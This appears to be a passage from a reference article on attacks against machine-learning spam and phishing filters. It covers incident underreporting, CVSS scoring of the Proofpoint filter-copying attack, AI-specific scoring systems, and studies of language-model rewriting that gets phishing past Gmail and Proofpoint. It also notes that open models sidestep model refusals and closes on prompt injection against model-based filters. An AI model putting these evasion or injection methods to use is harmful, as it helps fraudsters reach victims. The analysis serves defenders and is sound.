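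Several of them thought that weaknesses in AI attract more publicity than ordinary software flaws, which makes companies reluctant to disclose them. A company may even prefer not to look for them, because fixing a weakness may require expensive retraining, which may not work.

The participants disagreed about what to do when a weakness has no fix. One thought this was a reason for more secrecy, because publication would help attackers while defenders could do nothing. Another thought users should know about the weakness so they could protect themselves.

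The law may also discourage disclosure. Musser and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could accuse a company of deceptive practices if it exaggerates how robust its models are. A vendor that advertises a filter as nearly unbeatable would therefore risk such an accusation by describing how someone had beaten it. Prosecutions may not reveal these attacks either, because the main US anti-hacking law often depends on unauthorized access, and a spammer who sends an email to a public address hasn't broken into anything.

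Participants from industry and government said they would benefit from sharing information regularly, but that no trusted network for this existed in 2022. Companies could already warn others through national cybersecurity agencies, coordination centres and vendors' own security bulletins. These channels suit flaws in products that customers can update, but are less suitable for a mail provider that wants to tell its competitors, in confidence, about a new way of using votes to get spam into the inbox.

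As of 2026, anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, but it publishes the cases it accepts rather than keeping them confidential. MITRE also takes outside contributions, and Cunningham describes an expansion of ATLAS with industry partners that added more case studies. MITRE has a separate framework that describes fraudsters' methods in general. A case like the tax invoices could fit in either framework, so a count based on ATLAS alone may miss attacks that fraud investigators record elsewhere.

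### Which attacks are missing

The undercount is probably greatest for simple evasion. In July 2022, at least 100 of the pages processed by one company's phishing detector seemed designed to confuse it. A month later, a search for "evasion" in the entire AI Incident Database returned two results. Large mail providers see such tricks every day and have no reason to report each one. Adding the missing incidents would make the record far longer, but most would be more examples of blurred logos, hidden text and misspelled words.

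False votes are also likely to be underreported. The known cases became public because Microsoft went to court, a provider gave researchers access to its data, and a Google employee wrote a blog post. Google alone saw at least four large attempts within a few months. Other providers whose filters learn from users' reports are obvious targets too, so the total number of attempts is probably at least in the dozens, but there is no good evidence of how many succeeded.

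Fraud that causes a definite loss is harder to overlook, so the methods used probably go unrecorded more often than the crimes themselves.

The lack of recorded computed attacks is weak evidence about how often they happen. Suppose spammers carried out 1,000 simple attacks and 1,000 computed ones, and defenders identified 10% of the simple ones. The record would include about 100 simple attacks. It would very likely include at least one computed attack too, unless defenders identified fewer than about 0.3% of those. That rate would be very low if computed attacks were merely hard to notice, but it is conceivable when investigators can hardly ever prove that someone used gradients.

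Criminal markets provide better evidence about mass spam. Sellers have openly advertised Hotmail accounts, tests against antivirus products, and face videos and software for fake identity checks. Many spammers would want a program that could reliably compute a way past a large mail filter, and its seller would have to advertise it to reach them. Writing in 2018, Bursztein describes a market for evading detection but mentions no such product. Ordinary spammers were therefore unlikely to be using one widely, at least until then.

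This argument doesn't apply to an attacker who works alone or for a government. Someone who builds a tool to get a few emails to chosen victims has no reason to sell it, sends too few messages for analysts to find a pattern, and may not cause a loss that anyone traces to the filter. The public record would look much the same whether there had been no such attacks or several hundred.

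## Does CVSS rate these attacks too low?

Even a publicly recorded attack may get little attention if its severity score is low. Security teams usually know of more flaws than they have time to fix, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to help decide what to fix first. Most of the attacks described so far have no score, but the attack in which researchers copied Proofpoint's spam filter has a score of 3.7, or "low".

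### How the researchers copied the filter

Pearce and Landers (2019) presented the attack at DerbyCon, a security conference, and published the code later that year in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*. Proofpoint's filter added a header to emails showing how it had scored them. Pearce and Landers collected these scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. They used the copy to find wording that scored well, then put that wording into emails to the real filter. According to AVID (2023), the live system did not detect malicious emails written this way.

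A sender can't normally see the headers that a recipient's filter adds. But if he writes to an address that doesn't exist, a mail server behind the filter may return the message with those headers still attached, so he can collect scores without having an account at the company. More than ten years earlier, Taylor and his colleagues at Google had advised against putting scores in headers.

MITRE classes the case as an exercise by researchers at Silent Break Security, not as an incident. The vulnerability entered the public catalogue on 30 March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes the leaked scores and how an attacker could use them to write emails that score better, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

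### Proofpoint's reply

According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the attack affected all versions of its Email Protection product, but other defences remained in place. The copied engine, MLX, detects only spam, and Proofpoint uses other tools against viruses and malware. The "vast majority" of customers also had a second spam engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint also said it changes its spam rules every five minutes, and the product didn't directly use the copied score, which was an interim one, to block mail.

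The second engine is the best part of this defence. A copy trained on old scores can't predict the verdicts of a filter that varies by recipient, so beating one model wasn't enough to get past the whole system. But Proofpoint reported no test of the researchers' emails against the second engine, and "vast majority" implies that some customers relied on MLX alone.

The other points are weaker. An interim score is still useful to an attacker if the final score tends to rise and fall with it. New rules every five minutes may stop a particular campaign, but they don't necessarily change how the engine weighs most words. Daily retraining didn't protect Chrome's phishing filter from Lei and colleagues' attack either.

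Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent addresses at the filter, so that no other server would return it with the header. Customers could also switch off the header. Either step would stop new scores from leaking, but an attacker who had already trained a copy would still have it.

### How eight ratings become 3.7

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. An analyst produces a version 3.1 base score by choosing a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is, and one describes whether it reaches beyond the vulnerable component. The other three describe the harm to confidentiality (information the attacker learns), integrity (information the attacker falsifies), and availability (services the attacker interrupts).

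Proofpoint and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, give this attack the same CVSS values. Analysts abbreviate each metric and its value, so "AV:N" means the attack vector is "network". Most values correspond to a fixed number.

| Metric | Value | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | High: success takes preparation or luck | 0.44 |
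| Privileges required (PR) | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None: no one else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged: the harm stays within the component | – |
| Confidentiality (C) | Low: some information leaks | 0.22 |
| Integrity (I) | None | 0 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formulas. The analyst multiplies the first four numbers to get a score for exploitability, works out a score for impact, and adds the two:

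exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

base score = 2.22 + 1.41 = 3.63, which becomes 3.7

CVSS rounds scores up to the next tenth. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

The rating also depends on the version of CVSS. Intruder, a security company, lists the same attack under CVSS 2.0 with a score of 4.3, which is medium severity. Version 2.0 let analysts rate the attack's complexity as medium, but version 3.1 offers only low and high.

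### What happens if the misled filter counts

The published score covers only the leaked information. Integrity is set to "none", so the score leaves out harm from the filter's wrong verdicts, even though the purpose of the attack was to get malicious email delivered.

The following table shows this reference's own calculations of what the score would be if it included more of the harm. When an attack causes two kinds of harm, CVSS combines them so that the total can't exceed 1. Two low ratings give 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22), or 0.39, and multiplying by 6.42 gives an impact of 2.51. If the scope changes, analysts use a different formula for impact and multiply the final sum by 1.08:

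impact with changed scope = 7.52 × (combined harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined harm − 0.02)¹⁵

| Harm included | Values changed | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked information (published score) | None | 1.41 + 2.22 | 3.7, low |
| Leak and some wrong verdicts | I:L | 2.51 + 2.22 | 4.8, medium |
| Leak, some wrong verdicts and harm to mailboxes | I:L, S:C | 1.08 × (2.73 + 2.22) | 5.4, medium |
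| Leak and verdicts that no one can trust | I:H | 4.22 + 2.22 | 6.5, medium |
| Leak, verdicts that no one can trust and harm to mailboxes | I:H, S:C | 1.08 × (4.72 + 2.22) | 7.5, high |

Under the official CVSS guidance, reproduced in CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733*, analysts should limit the impact to a "reasonable, final outcome" that an attacker can be expected to achieve.

A score of 4.8 seems to fit this guidance, because a spam filter's verdict is information that the mail server and the reader rely on, and the researchers could make some verdicts wrong. An analyst might object that the attacker only chose the words of his own email and falsified nothing inside Proofpoint's product. But on that view, an evasion attack that leaks nothing would have no impact at all, however much malicious mail it delivered. It also shouldn't have a CVE record, because according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*,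 a CVE record should involve some harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The score of 5.4 is harder to justify. Scope changes only when an attack crosses a security boundary and harms a component that a different authority controls. A company's mailboxes are often on a separate server from its filter, so there may be such a boundary, but receiving an unwanted message doesn't damage a mailbox. NIST shows that NVD analysts rejected a changed scope in another case because no one had identified the boundary.

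The analyst could point to a more serious harm beyond the filter, such as a stolen password. But the recipient then has to click a link and type the password, so user interaction is no longer "none". The value for user interaction falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and the score drops from 5.4 to 4.7, slightly lower than if the analyst had ignored the mailboxes.

The facts don't support a score of 7.5. CVSS rates integrity loss as high when the attacker can falsify everything the component protects, or something whose loss has direct and serious consequences. Pearce and Landers only improved their emails' scores on one spam engine. Even if an analyst accepted the high rating, requiring the recipient to act would reduce the score to 6.9 (medium).

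The published score may also be inconsistent, because its high complexity rating seems to describe the whole attack while its impact rating covers only the first step. That step, reading scores from returned emails, is easy. Training a copy of the filter and finding wording that gets past it takes effort. Scoring the leak alone, with low complexity, would give 5.3. Scoring the whole attack, including the misled filter, gives 4.8. The published values are consistent only if the leaked information is taken to be the filter's inner workings, which an attacker can learn only by building the copy.

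The official score therefore looks about 1 to 1.5 points too low. Correcting it would raise the rating from low to medium, but a team that deals with high and critical flaws first would still leave this one for later.

### Flaws without an owner

Critics' complaints about CVSS go beyond one questionable score. A typical CVE entry describes a mistake in a particular product, which the vendor can correct in a new version. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explored what would happen if weaknesses in machine learning had CVE numbers too.

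Their example was a warning about gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors. Attackers can make classifiers trained this way misclassify inputs. No company owns the method, so no vendor is responsible for a fix, and no one knows how to use it to train a model that resists all such attacks. Spring and colleagues concluded that under the catalogue's rules, the weakness would get one number covering every product that uses the method.

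They then tried to score it. An attacker can work remotely and automatically, without an account or any action by someone else. The harm can spread from the model to whatever it controls. CVSS uses the reasonable worst case, so they considered a self-driving car that changes lanes and crashes, and rated the loss of integrity and availability as high. The formula gives 10.4, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

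Spring and colleagues thought this was probably unreasonable, and suspected that the problem lay in CVSS, not in the severity of the weakness. The same weakness in a spam filter might let through an advertisement for watches. If its only effect were a low loss of integrity within the filter, it would score 5.3 by this reference's calculation. CVSS can therefore rate attacks on machine learning too high or too low, depending on whether the analyst scores a method in general or one product that uses it.

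The Proofpoint entry also shows that such attacks fit the catalogue badly. NIST lists versions "through 2019-09-08" as vulnerable, which suggests that later ones were safe, but Proofpoint said that all versions were affected. That date is the day before the one MITRE gives for the attack, so it may only reflect when the researchers made their work public. NIST also files the weakness under "Incorrect Comparison", although the catalogue's list of general weaknesses has a category for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly.

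Attacks that transfer between models cause a similar problem. Many of the phishing pages that Lei and colleagues developed against Chrome's filter also got past Bitdefender's. Bitdefender's users would have learned nothing from a CVE entry for Chrome, and no one could have listed every other product that the pages might get past.

An attack without a CVE number is also easy to overlook. Spring and colleagues explain that many security tools identify the software a company runs and look up its CVE numbers. US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean those in the NVD. The catalogue's rules in 2020 excluded products that were not available publicly or under licence, so they would probably have excluded a filter that a company built only for its own platform. For most attacks on spam filters, having no score may matter more than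 whether CVSS would rate them too low.

### Attacks that work some of the time

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. Attack complexity comes closest, but it has only two values. Suppose two ways of disguising spam take the same preparation, but one gets 2% of messages past a filter and the other gets 60% past it. They would have the same score, although a spammer who sends ten million messages would get 200,000 delivered with the first and six million with the second.

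A low success rate usually makes an attack on ordinary software less serious, but it matters less to spammers because they can send more messages. A score based on a single attempt would therefore miss much of the harm. The base score also doesn't depend on the number of people affected, so a weakness in a filter with 1,000 users gets the same score as an identical one in a filter with a billion.

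Other complaints concern the three kinds of harm that CVSS scores. In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen propose rating AI vulnerabilities by which qualities they undermine, such as accuracy, fairness or reliability. They add a seven-step scale for how far the system departs from its designers' intent and how much control the attacker has. The scale runs from a system that works correctly to one that follows an attacker's directions and acts outside its intended limits.

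This describes a misled filter better than "integrity: low" does. An attacker who can choose which message gets through has more control than one who makes a filter slightly less accurate for everyone, and CVSS has no obvious way to record the difference. Even the most skilful evasion of a spam filter would be some way from the top of the scale, because the filter would still only be sorting mail. Pispa and Halunen tried their system on two known vulnerabilities, too few to show whether different analysts would agree on the ratings.

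SecurityWeek reports that experts on healthcare and industrial systems had also long considered CVSS scores misleading because the scores omitted important factors. FIRST responded in version 3.1 with a standard way for an industry to add its own metrics while keeping the official ones. Providers of spam filters could use this to add a success rate or the number of mailboxes at risk.

### Scoring 56 attacks

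In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether CVSS and three other rating systems could distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types. The types included evasion, poisoning, model extraction and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

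Scoring so many attacks by hand would have taken experts months, so the researchers had three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) do it. They combined the three answers for each metric and checked the models' reasoning themselves. They measured how much the CVSS ratings varied using entropy, which is zero if every attack gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are evenly spread.

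The ratings varied little, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many CVSS metrics are unsuitable for such attacks. More general metrics distinguished between the attacks better. It isn't surprising that some CVSS metrics were uninformative. For example, almost anyone who attacks an online language model does so over a network, so the attack vector is nearly always the same.

But little variation doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. The attacks might be about equally severe, and combining three answers into one score also tends to remove differences. Random scores would vary a lot and still be useless. To show that CVSS rates the attacks badly, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of how harmful each one was.

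They tested their method on nine older vulnerabilities that already had official CVSS ratings. The models chose exactly the same values for seven. For one of the other two, the models' rating was that an attacker needed no privileges, while the official rating was that an attacker needed high privileges. That difference raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. The test was also easier than rating the 56 attacks, which had no official ratings. The ratings for the nine vulnerabilities had been public for years, so the models may have learned them in training.

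Only eight of the 56 were evasion attacks, and all of them targeted language models. The study therefore supports the view that CVSS distinguishes poorly between attacks on AI systems, but it can't show whether CVSS rates attacks on spam filters too low.

### Severity is not risk

Defenders of CVSS reply that critics expect it to measure risk, which it was never meant to do. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, a CVSS score expresses severity, and people shouldn't rely on it alone to assess risk. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what a particular organization could lose. A bank and a hobby club might run the same vulnerable filter, but fraudsters have far more reason to attack the bank.

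This answers some of the complaints. The number of spammers who would bother to copy Proofpoint's filter and the number of mailboxes a customer has are both matters of risk. The complaint about the share of altered messages that get through is harder to dismiss, because that share describes the weakness itself.

According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score assumes the reasonable worst case across different environments, so Proofpoint's other defences don't justify a low score either. For this attack, the worst case would be a customer who used MLX without the second engine. Other customers can adjust the score for their own situation with CVSS's environmental metrics.

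The next table does this for the attack, starting from the alternative score of 4.8. The figures are this reference's own.

| Customer | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses MLX alone | None | 4.8 |
| Uses MLX alone and considers correct verdicts especially important | Integrity counts 1.5 times as much | 5.3 |
| Has a second engine that blocks the altered emails | No loss of integrity | 3.7 |
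| Switched off the header before anyone collected scores | No leak, so no copy | 0 |

A low score may therefore be right for most of Proofpoint's customers, as the company argued, but they should arrive at it by adjusting a higher base score. Customers may never adjust the score, though. Spring and colleagues observe that many organizations treat the base score as an important factor in deciding what to fix, although it isn't supposed to set priorities on its own. An unadjusted low base score can make the few customers without a second engine think they are safe.

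### What version 4.0 repairs

Under CVSS 4.0, analysts no longer have to decide whether harm to mailboxes changes the scope. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the version's six impact metrics: confidentiality, integrity and availability for the vulnerable system, and the same three for "subsequent" systems that the attack affects through it. An analyst could record a low loss of integrity for the filter and another for whatever the delivered emails damage. Version 3.1 has only one set of impact ratings, for the most affected component.

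The analyst still has to decide what counts as harm. If the analyst doesn't count the filter's wrong verdict as a loss of integrity, a second set of metrics doesn't help. CVSS also still has no metric for success rates or for attacks that transfer to other products. Money that a victim sends to a fraudster doesn't fit easily into any of the six categories.

Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which let a vendor record, for instance, whether attackers can automate an attack. That would be useful to know about spam, but according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), these metrics don't change the score, so a team that sorts flaws by score would miss them.

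Under version 4.0, vendors still set the base score and customers still refine it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as one for an "unmitigated environment", so a vendor who followed it would not lower the score even if most customers have a second engine. The NVD hasn't scored the Proofpoint attack under version 4.0, so there is no official figure for how much the changes would affect its score.

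### Systems designed for machine learning

Several groups have developed alternatives to CVSS. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) asked security experts how much different attributes of an attack should count. They used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights.

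Suppose the experts consider the access an attacker needs three times as important as the knowledge he needs, so access has a weight of 75% and knowledge 25%. An attack rated 0.8 for ease of access and 0.4 for how little knowledge it takes would score 0.7. With equal weights, it would score 0.6.

Bitton and colleagues describe access in much more detail than CVSS does. They distinguish an attacker who sees a model's scores from one who sees only its decisions, and Proofpoint's header let attackers see the scores. They also added attacks on models to a program that maps how an attacker could move through a company's network. A company could use it to see whether an attacker would first need to break into a server or could start by sending an email.

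*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) estimates risk as well as severity. A model's owner fills in a questionnaire about how the model works, how easily a particular kind of attacker could reach it and how harmful different failures would be. FRAME then compares the answers with a list of attacks, looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research, and ranks the threats to that model.

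FRAME addresses two of the main complaints about CVSS, because its ranking includes success rates and depends on the system's surroundings. But many published experiments gave the attacker more access than a mail provider would, so their success rates can be misleading for a spam filter. FRAME tries to allow for this by selecting comparable experiments and taking into account what the attacker can do. It can't make up for missing results, however, such as a test against a large provider's complete defences.

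The third system comes from OWASP, a non-profit organization best known for its lists of security risks in web applications. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest version of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to March 2026, and Spektion (2026), a security company, still gave 0.8 as the current version in the middle of the year. AIVSS is for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the distance to 10:

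AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ratings for ten characteristics of the agent, such as its autonomy, its access to tools and its memory. Each is rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether anyone has used the attack, and M is lower if the company has good protections.

A weakness with a CVSS 4.0 score of 4.0, a published demonstration (T = 0.97) and no special protection (M = 1) would have an AIVSS score of 5.2 in a simple filter with an F of 2. In an agent that reads email and can make payments, F might be 8 and the score 8.7. The difference is reasonable because an agent might act on a bad email, while a filter would only deliver it. But spam filter evasion is not among the ten core risks that OWASP scores, so AIVSS would be of little use to most mail providers unless they also run agents.

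AIVSS also gives a published demonstration almost the same weight as a real attack, with a T of 0.97 instead of 1. OWASP justifies this by saying that people can often write attacks on agents in plain language and that AI can quickly turn a demonstration into a working attack. The history of spam filters is a reason for more caution, because researchers had shown by 2005 how to find the best words for beating a filter, but there is still no confirmed case on record of a spammer calculating them.

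*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a newer proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for a rating similar to CVSS that covers only jailbreaks. It would grade a jailbreak by what it enables the user to do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Measuring how widely an attack works would be useful for spam filters too, because it could show whether a trick transfers from one provider to another.

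### Do the scores predict losses?

None of the three fuller systems takes its numbers from losses that attacks have caused.

| System | Where the numbers come from | Evidence offered for them |
|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues | Experts' comparisons of attack attributes | The experts' judgement |
| FRAME | Owners' answers, an expert-checked list of attacks and published success rates | Agreement with experts and owners on six systems |
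| AIVSS 0.8 | CVSS 4.0, ratings of the agent and factors chosen by consensus | Worked examples, with calibration planned |

FRAME has the best evidence. One of the six systems was for email security and another scored customer feedback in online shopping, so both were similar to systems that spammers and fraudsters have attacked. But agreement with experts shows only that the program can reproduce their opinion. If experts rate computed attacks too high because they read the same papers, FRAME would rate them too high as well.

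OWASP acknowledges this limitation, calling the lowest value of M, 0.67, a "provisional anchor" that it plans to adjust once organizations report how well their protections work. It also warns that a one-point difference doesn't represent the same increase in harm everywhere on the scale, and tells users not to average scores. CVSS has a similar weakness, because its formula also depends largely on experts' views of how much each metric should count.

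A mail provider could test any of these systems on its own records. It could rank the possible attacks on its filter in January, then compare that ranking in December with the harm each attack caused during the year. For spam, the harm might be the number of unwanted messages delivered, and for phishing, the number of stolen accounts. The provider would also have to check a random sample of delivered mail, because an attack that always got past the filter would otherwise look harmless.

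## Do language models make evasion cheaper?

According to the economic argument, spammers avoid sophisticated attacks because simpler ones pay better. That depends on what the attacks cost. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos thought the expensive part of an attack was producing many variants with no shared trait for a defender to block. That cost has fallen for email, because anyone can now get variants from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write and reword messages on request.

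### How rewriting works

The spammer gives the model a message and asks for a new version that keeps the link and the request. For each word or word fragment, the model calculates how likely each possible continuation is and picks one partly at random, so the same prompt usually produces a different version each time. If a message has ten sentences and each can be worded in five ways, there are almost ten million versions, and a signature of the exact text would match only one.

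A spammer can pad a message with innocent words to outweigh the suspicious ones, or have a language model rewrite it to remove them. In the earlier naive Bayes example, it took four added words to offset two suspicious ones. If a model replaces those two with neutral words, the odds of spam fall to about even with nothing added. The spammer doesn't need to know which words the filter counts against him, because he can ask the model for a calmer, more businesslike message.

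For *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) paid $2.45 to have OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo process 1,443 spam emails, or 0.17 cents each. In the earlier example of fake sunglasses, a message was worth 0.002 cents, so a unique version for every recipient would cost 85 times what it earned. But if each version went to 10,000 people, a campaign of 50 million messages would need 5,000 versions. They would cost $8.50, and the campaign would earn up to $1,000.

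The model refused about a fifth of the requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95% of them. Refusals won't stop a determined spammer, who can run an open model on their own computer.

### Rewritten mail against working filters

Josten and Weis tested the rewritten spam on SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, in its default configuration, starting with spam that the filter had caught. When the emails kept their original headers, 107 of 1,135 rewritten ones (9.4%) got through. With most of the headers removed, 101 of 137 (73.7%) did. Replacing individual words that appeared on a list of about 750 suspicious words got at most 0.4% through.

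The 73.7% covers only a small part of the spam. Removing the headers had already let 91% through before any rewriting, and the 137 emails came from the remainder. Rewriting raised the share of missed spam from 91% to 95.8%. With the headers in place, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.8% by this reference's calculation, which counts refused emails as still blocked. The spam was almost 20 years old, and Josten and Weis acknowledge that its age and their choice of filter may have affected the results.

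Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, tested harder targets, including Gmail and Proofpoint. They had GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing emails from a public collection twice, first with a simple instruction and then with three good rewrites to imitate. One original email threatened to block the reader's account within 24 hours, but the rewrite politely mentioned that an upgrade was available. The table shows the share of phishing emails that each filter missed.

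| Filter | Original | Simple rewriting | Rewriting guided by examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% |
| Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% |

These percentages come from the paper's counts of missed emails. Its printed detection rates differ slightly, apparently because the labels for phishing and legitimate mail are partly swapped.

Gmail missed more than ten times as many emails after the guided rewriting, though it still caught four out of five. The examples helped much less with a second collection of 400 longer scam emails. Gmail missed 49 of those after simple rewriting and 51 after guided rewriting. The corresponding numbers for Proofpoint were 27 and 24.

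The change in each filter's performance is more informative than the exact rates. Gmail sent 27 of 600 legitimate test emails to spam, a false positive rate of 4.5%. Few users would tolerate that, so the test mail probably looked unusual for reasons other than its wording. A few hundred test emails also don't build up the kind of sending record that helps filters identify bulk spammers.

### Generated mail and a defence against misspelling

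Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues got a more reassuring result with their own filters in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (October 2025). They had ChatGPT and Llama write about 300 phishing emails and kept the 88 most convincing. Their best filter caught all 88 and 93.1% of conventional phishing emails.

But the same filter wrongly flagged about 5.5% of legitimate mail, as calculated from its published precision. All its legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, between 1997 and 2002, so the filter may have partly learned to distinguish Enron's office mail from everything else. If so, it would catch new phishing emails whether a person or a language model wrote them. Another of the team's filters caught only 47% of the generated emails.

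Kulal and colleagues also tested a defence that corrects spelling and splits run-together words before the text reaches the filter. Their automated attacks misspelled words in phishing emails until a filter accepted them. After only basic cleaning, one filter recognized 15.8% of the emails that had got past it, while a version with the defence recognized 94.2%. But the attacks weren't designed to survive spelling correction, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

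This defence has little to correct in a fluent email from a language model. It improved detection of the generated emails in nine of the 15 filters and worsened it in the other six. Retraining seems more useful. When Afane and colleagues trained three simple filters on mail that included rewritten phishing emails, the filters' accuracy on such emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. The training examples closely resembled the attack, as they did in Salman and colleagues' tests on altered text messages.

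### How much malicious mail is machine-written

It's hard to tell whether a person or a language model wrote an email. The security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago assumed that people wrote all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and counted any that a detector attributed to AI as false positives. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports the results for mail from February 2022 to April 2025.

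The *Phishing Trends Report* from Hoxhunt, a security training company, instead covers phishing that got past email filters and that users reported. It draws on reports from 4 million users.

| Type of mail | Period | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (Barracuda) | April 2025 | 51% |
| Business email compromise (Barracuda) | April 2025 | 14% |
| Reported phishing (Hoxhunt) | January–November 2025 | Under 5% |
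| Reported phishing (Hoxhunt) | December 2025 | 56% |
| Reported phishing (Hoxhunt) | January 2026 | 40% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier to request a payment. These emails are often short and aimed at one person, so the fraudster has less need for thousands of versions, which may be why the share was lower.

The two companies also looked for different signs. Barracuda's detectors analysed the text. Hoxhunt looked for signs that included descriptive comments in an email's HTML code, according to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*. A phisher who used AI only to correct their English would leave no such comments, so Hoxhunt may have missed many machine-written emails before December. The sudden rise could also reflect a few large campaigns that used the same tool.

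Such comments are the kind of shared trait Berlin expected attack tools to leave. A language model can word each email differently and still put the same recognizable code in all of them.

### Better written or better at getting through?

Barracuda's figures don't show that machine-written spam evades filters better, because the company had already detected the emails it analyzed. If half of all spam were machine-written and it got through twice as often as other spam, it would make up two thirds of the spam that reached inboxes. Testing for such a difference requires knowing the machine-written share of all spam and of the spam that reaches inboxes. Both shares must be measured in the same way on the same mail, so combining Barracuda's figures with Hoxhunt's wouldn't work.

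The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency than those written by people. Some were reworded versions of one another, which suggested to Barracuda that attackers were testing which wording worked best. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and reduce errors. The evidence for reducing errors is more direct, since the researchers could see the better grammar but had to infer that attackers wanted to evade filters.

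*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested 7,700 participants and found that personalized machine-written emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones. The increase came from the personal details, which the researchers' program collected automatically through web searches. Generic emails did equally well whether people or a model had written them, so better grammar alone may not fool many more people.

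Automating research on targets changes the economics more than cheap rewording does, because finding personal details, such as the names of people's dogs, used to cost too much at scale. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a tool that produced accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases. Its fully automated emails did as well as those of human experts, at 54%. The study's upper estimate, which comes from a model of the costs rather than the income of real criminals, is that automation could make large campaigns 50 times as profitable. Berlin's argument was already weakest for targeted fraud, and automation makes such fraud possible on a much larger scale.

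### What new wording can't hide

A phisher who rewrites every sentence of an email still needs the recipient to do something. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and found that in 73% of them the sender asked the reader to follow a link. The provider can check where the link leads regardless of how the email is worded. Reputation and authentication checks don't depend on the wording either.

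Phishers can avoid links too. Among emails about invoices, the share that asked the reader to respond by other means, such as telephone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Many of these emails had the fake invoice in a PDF and little text in the body. Park and colleagues conclude that a filter that reads only the text would have little to examine in many of them, a problem that rewording does not affect.

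Defenders can also use language models to read mail. In the spear-phishing study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly, with no false positives, but this is a small sample for judging a filter. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, the true false positive rate could have been as high as about 0.8%. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose nearly three a week.

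Language models weren't clearly better than existing filters at catching rewritten mail. Afane and colleagues found that, of the 400 scam emails rewritten with examples, Meta's Llama 3 missed 33, Gmail missed 51 and Proofpoint missed 24. The models they tested are more than two years old, and both attackers and defenders now have access to much better ones.

### Emails addressed to the filter

Using a language model as a filter creates a weakness that word-counting filters don't have. The model receives its operator's instructions and the email as a single stream of text, with no completely reliable boundary between them. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, which means writing part of the email to influence the model, for instance by telling it that the message is safe. Park and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to sort their phishing emails, guarded against this by instructing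 the model to treat each email only as material to classify.

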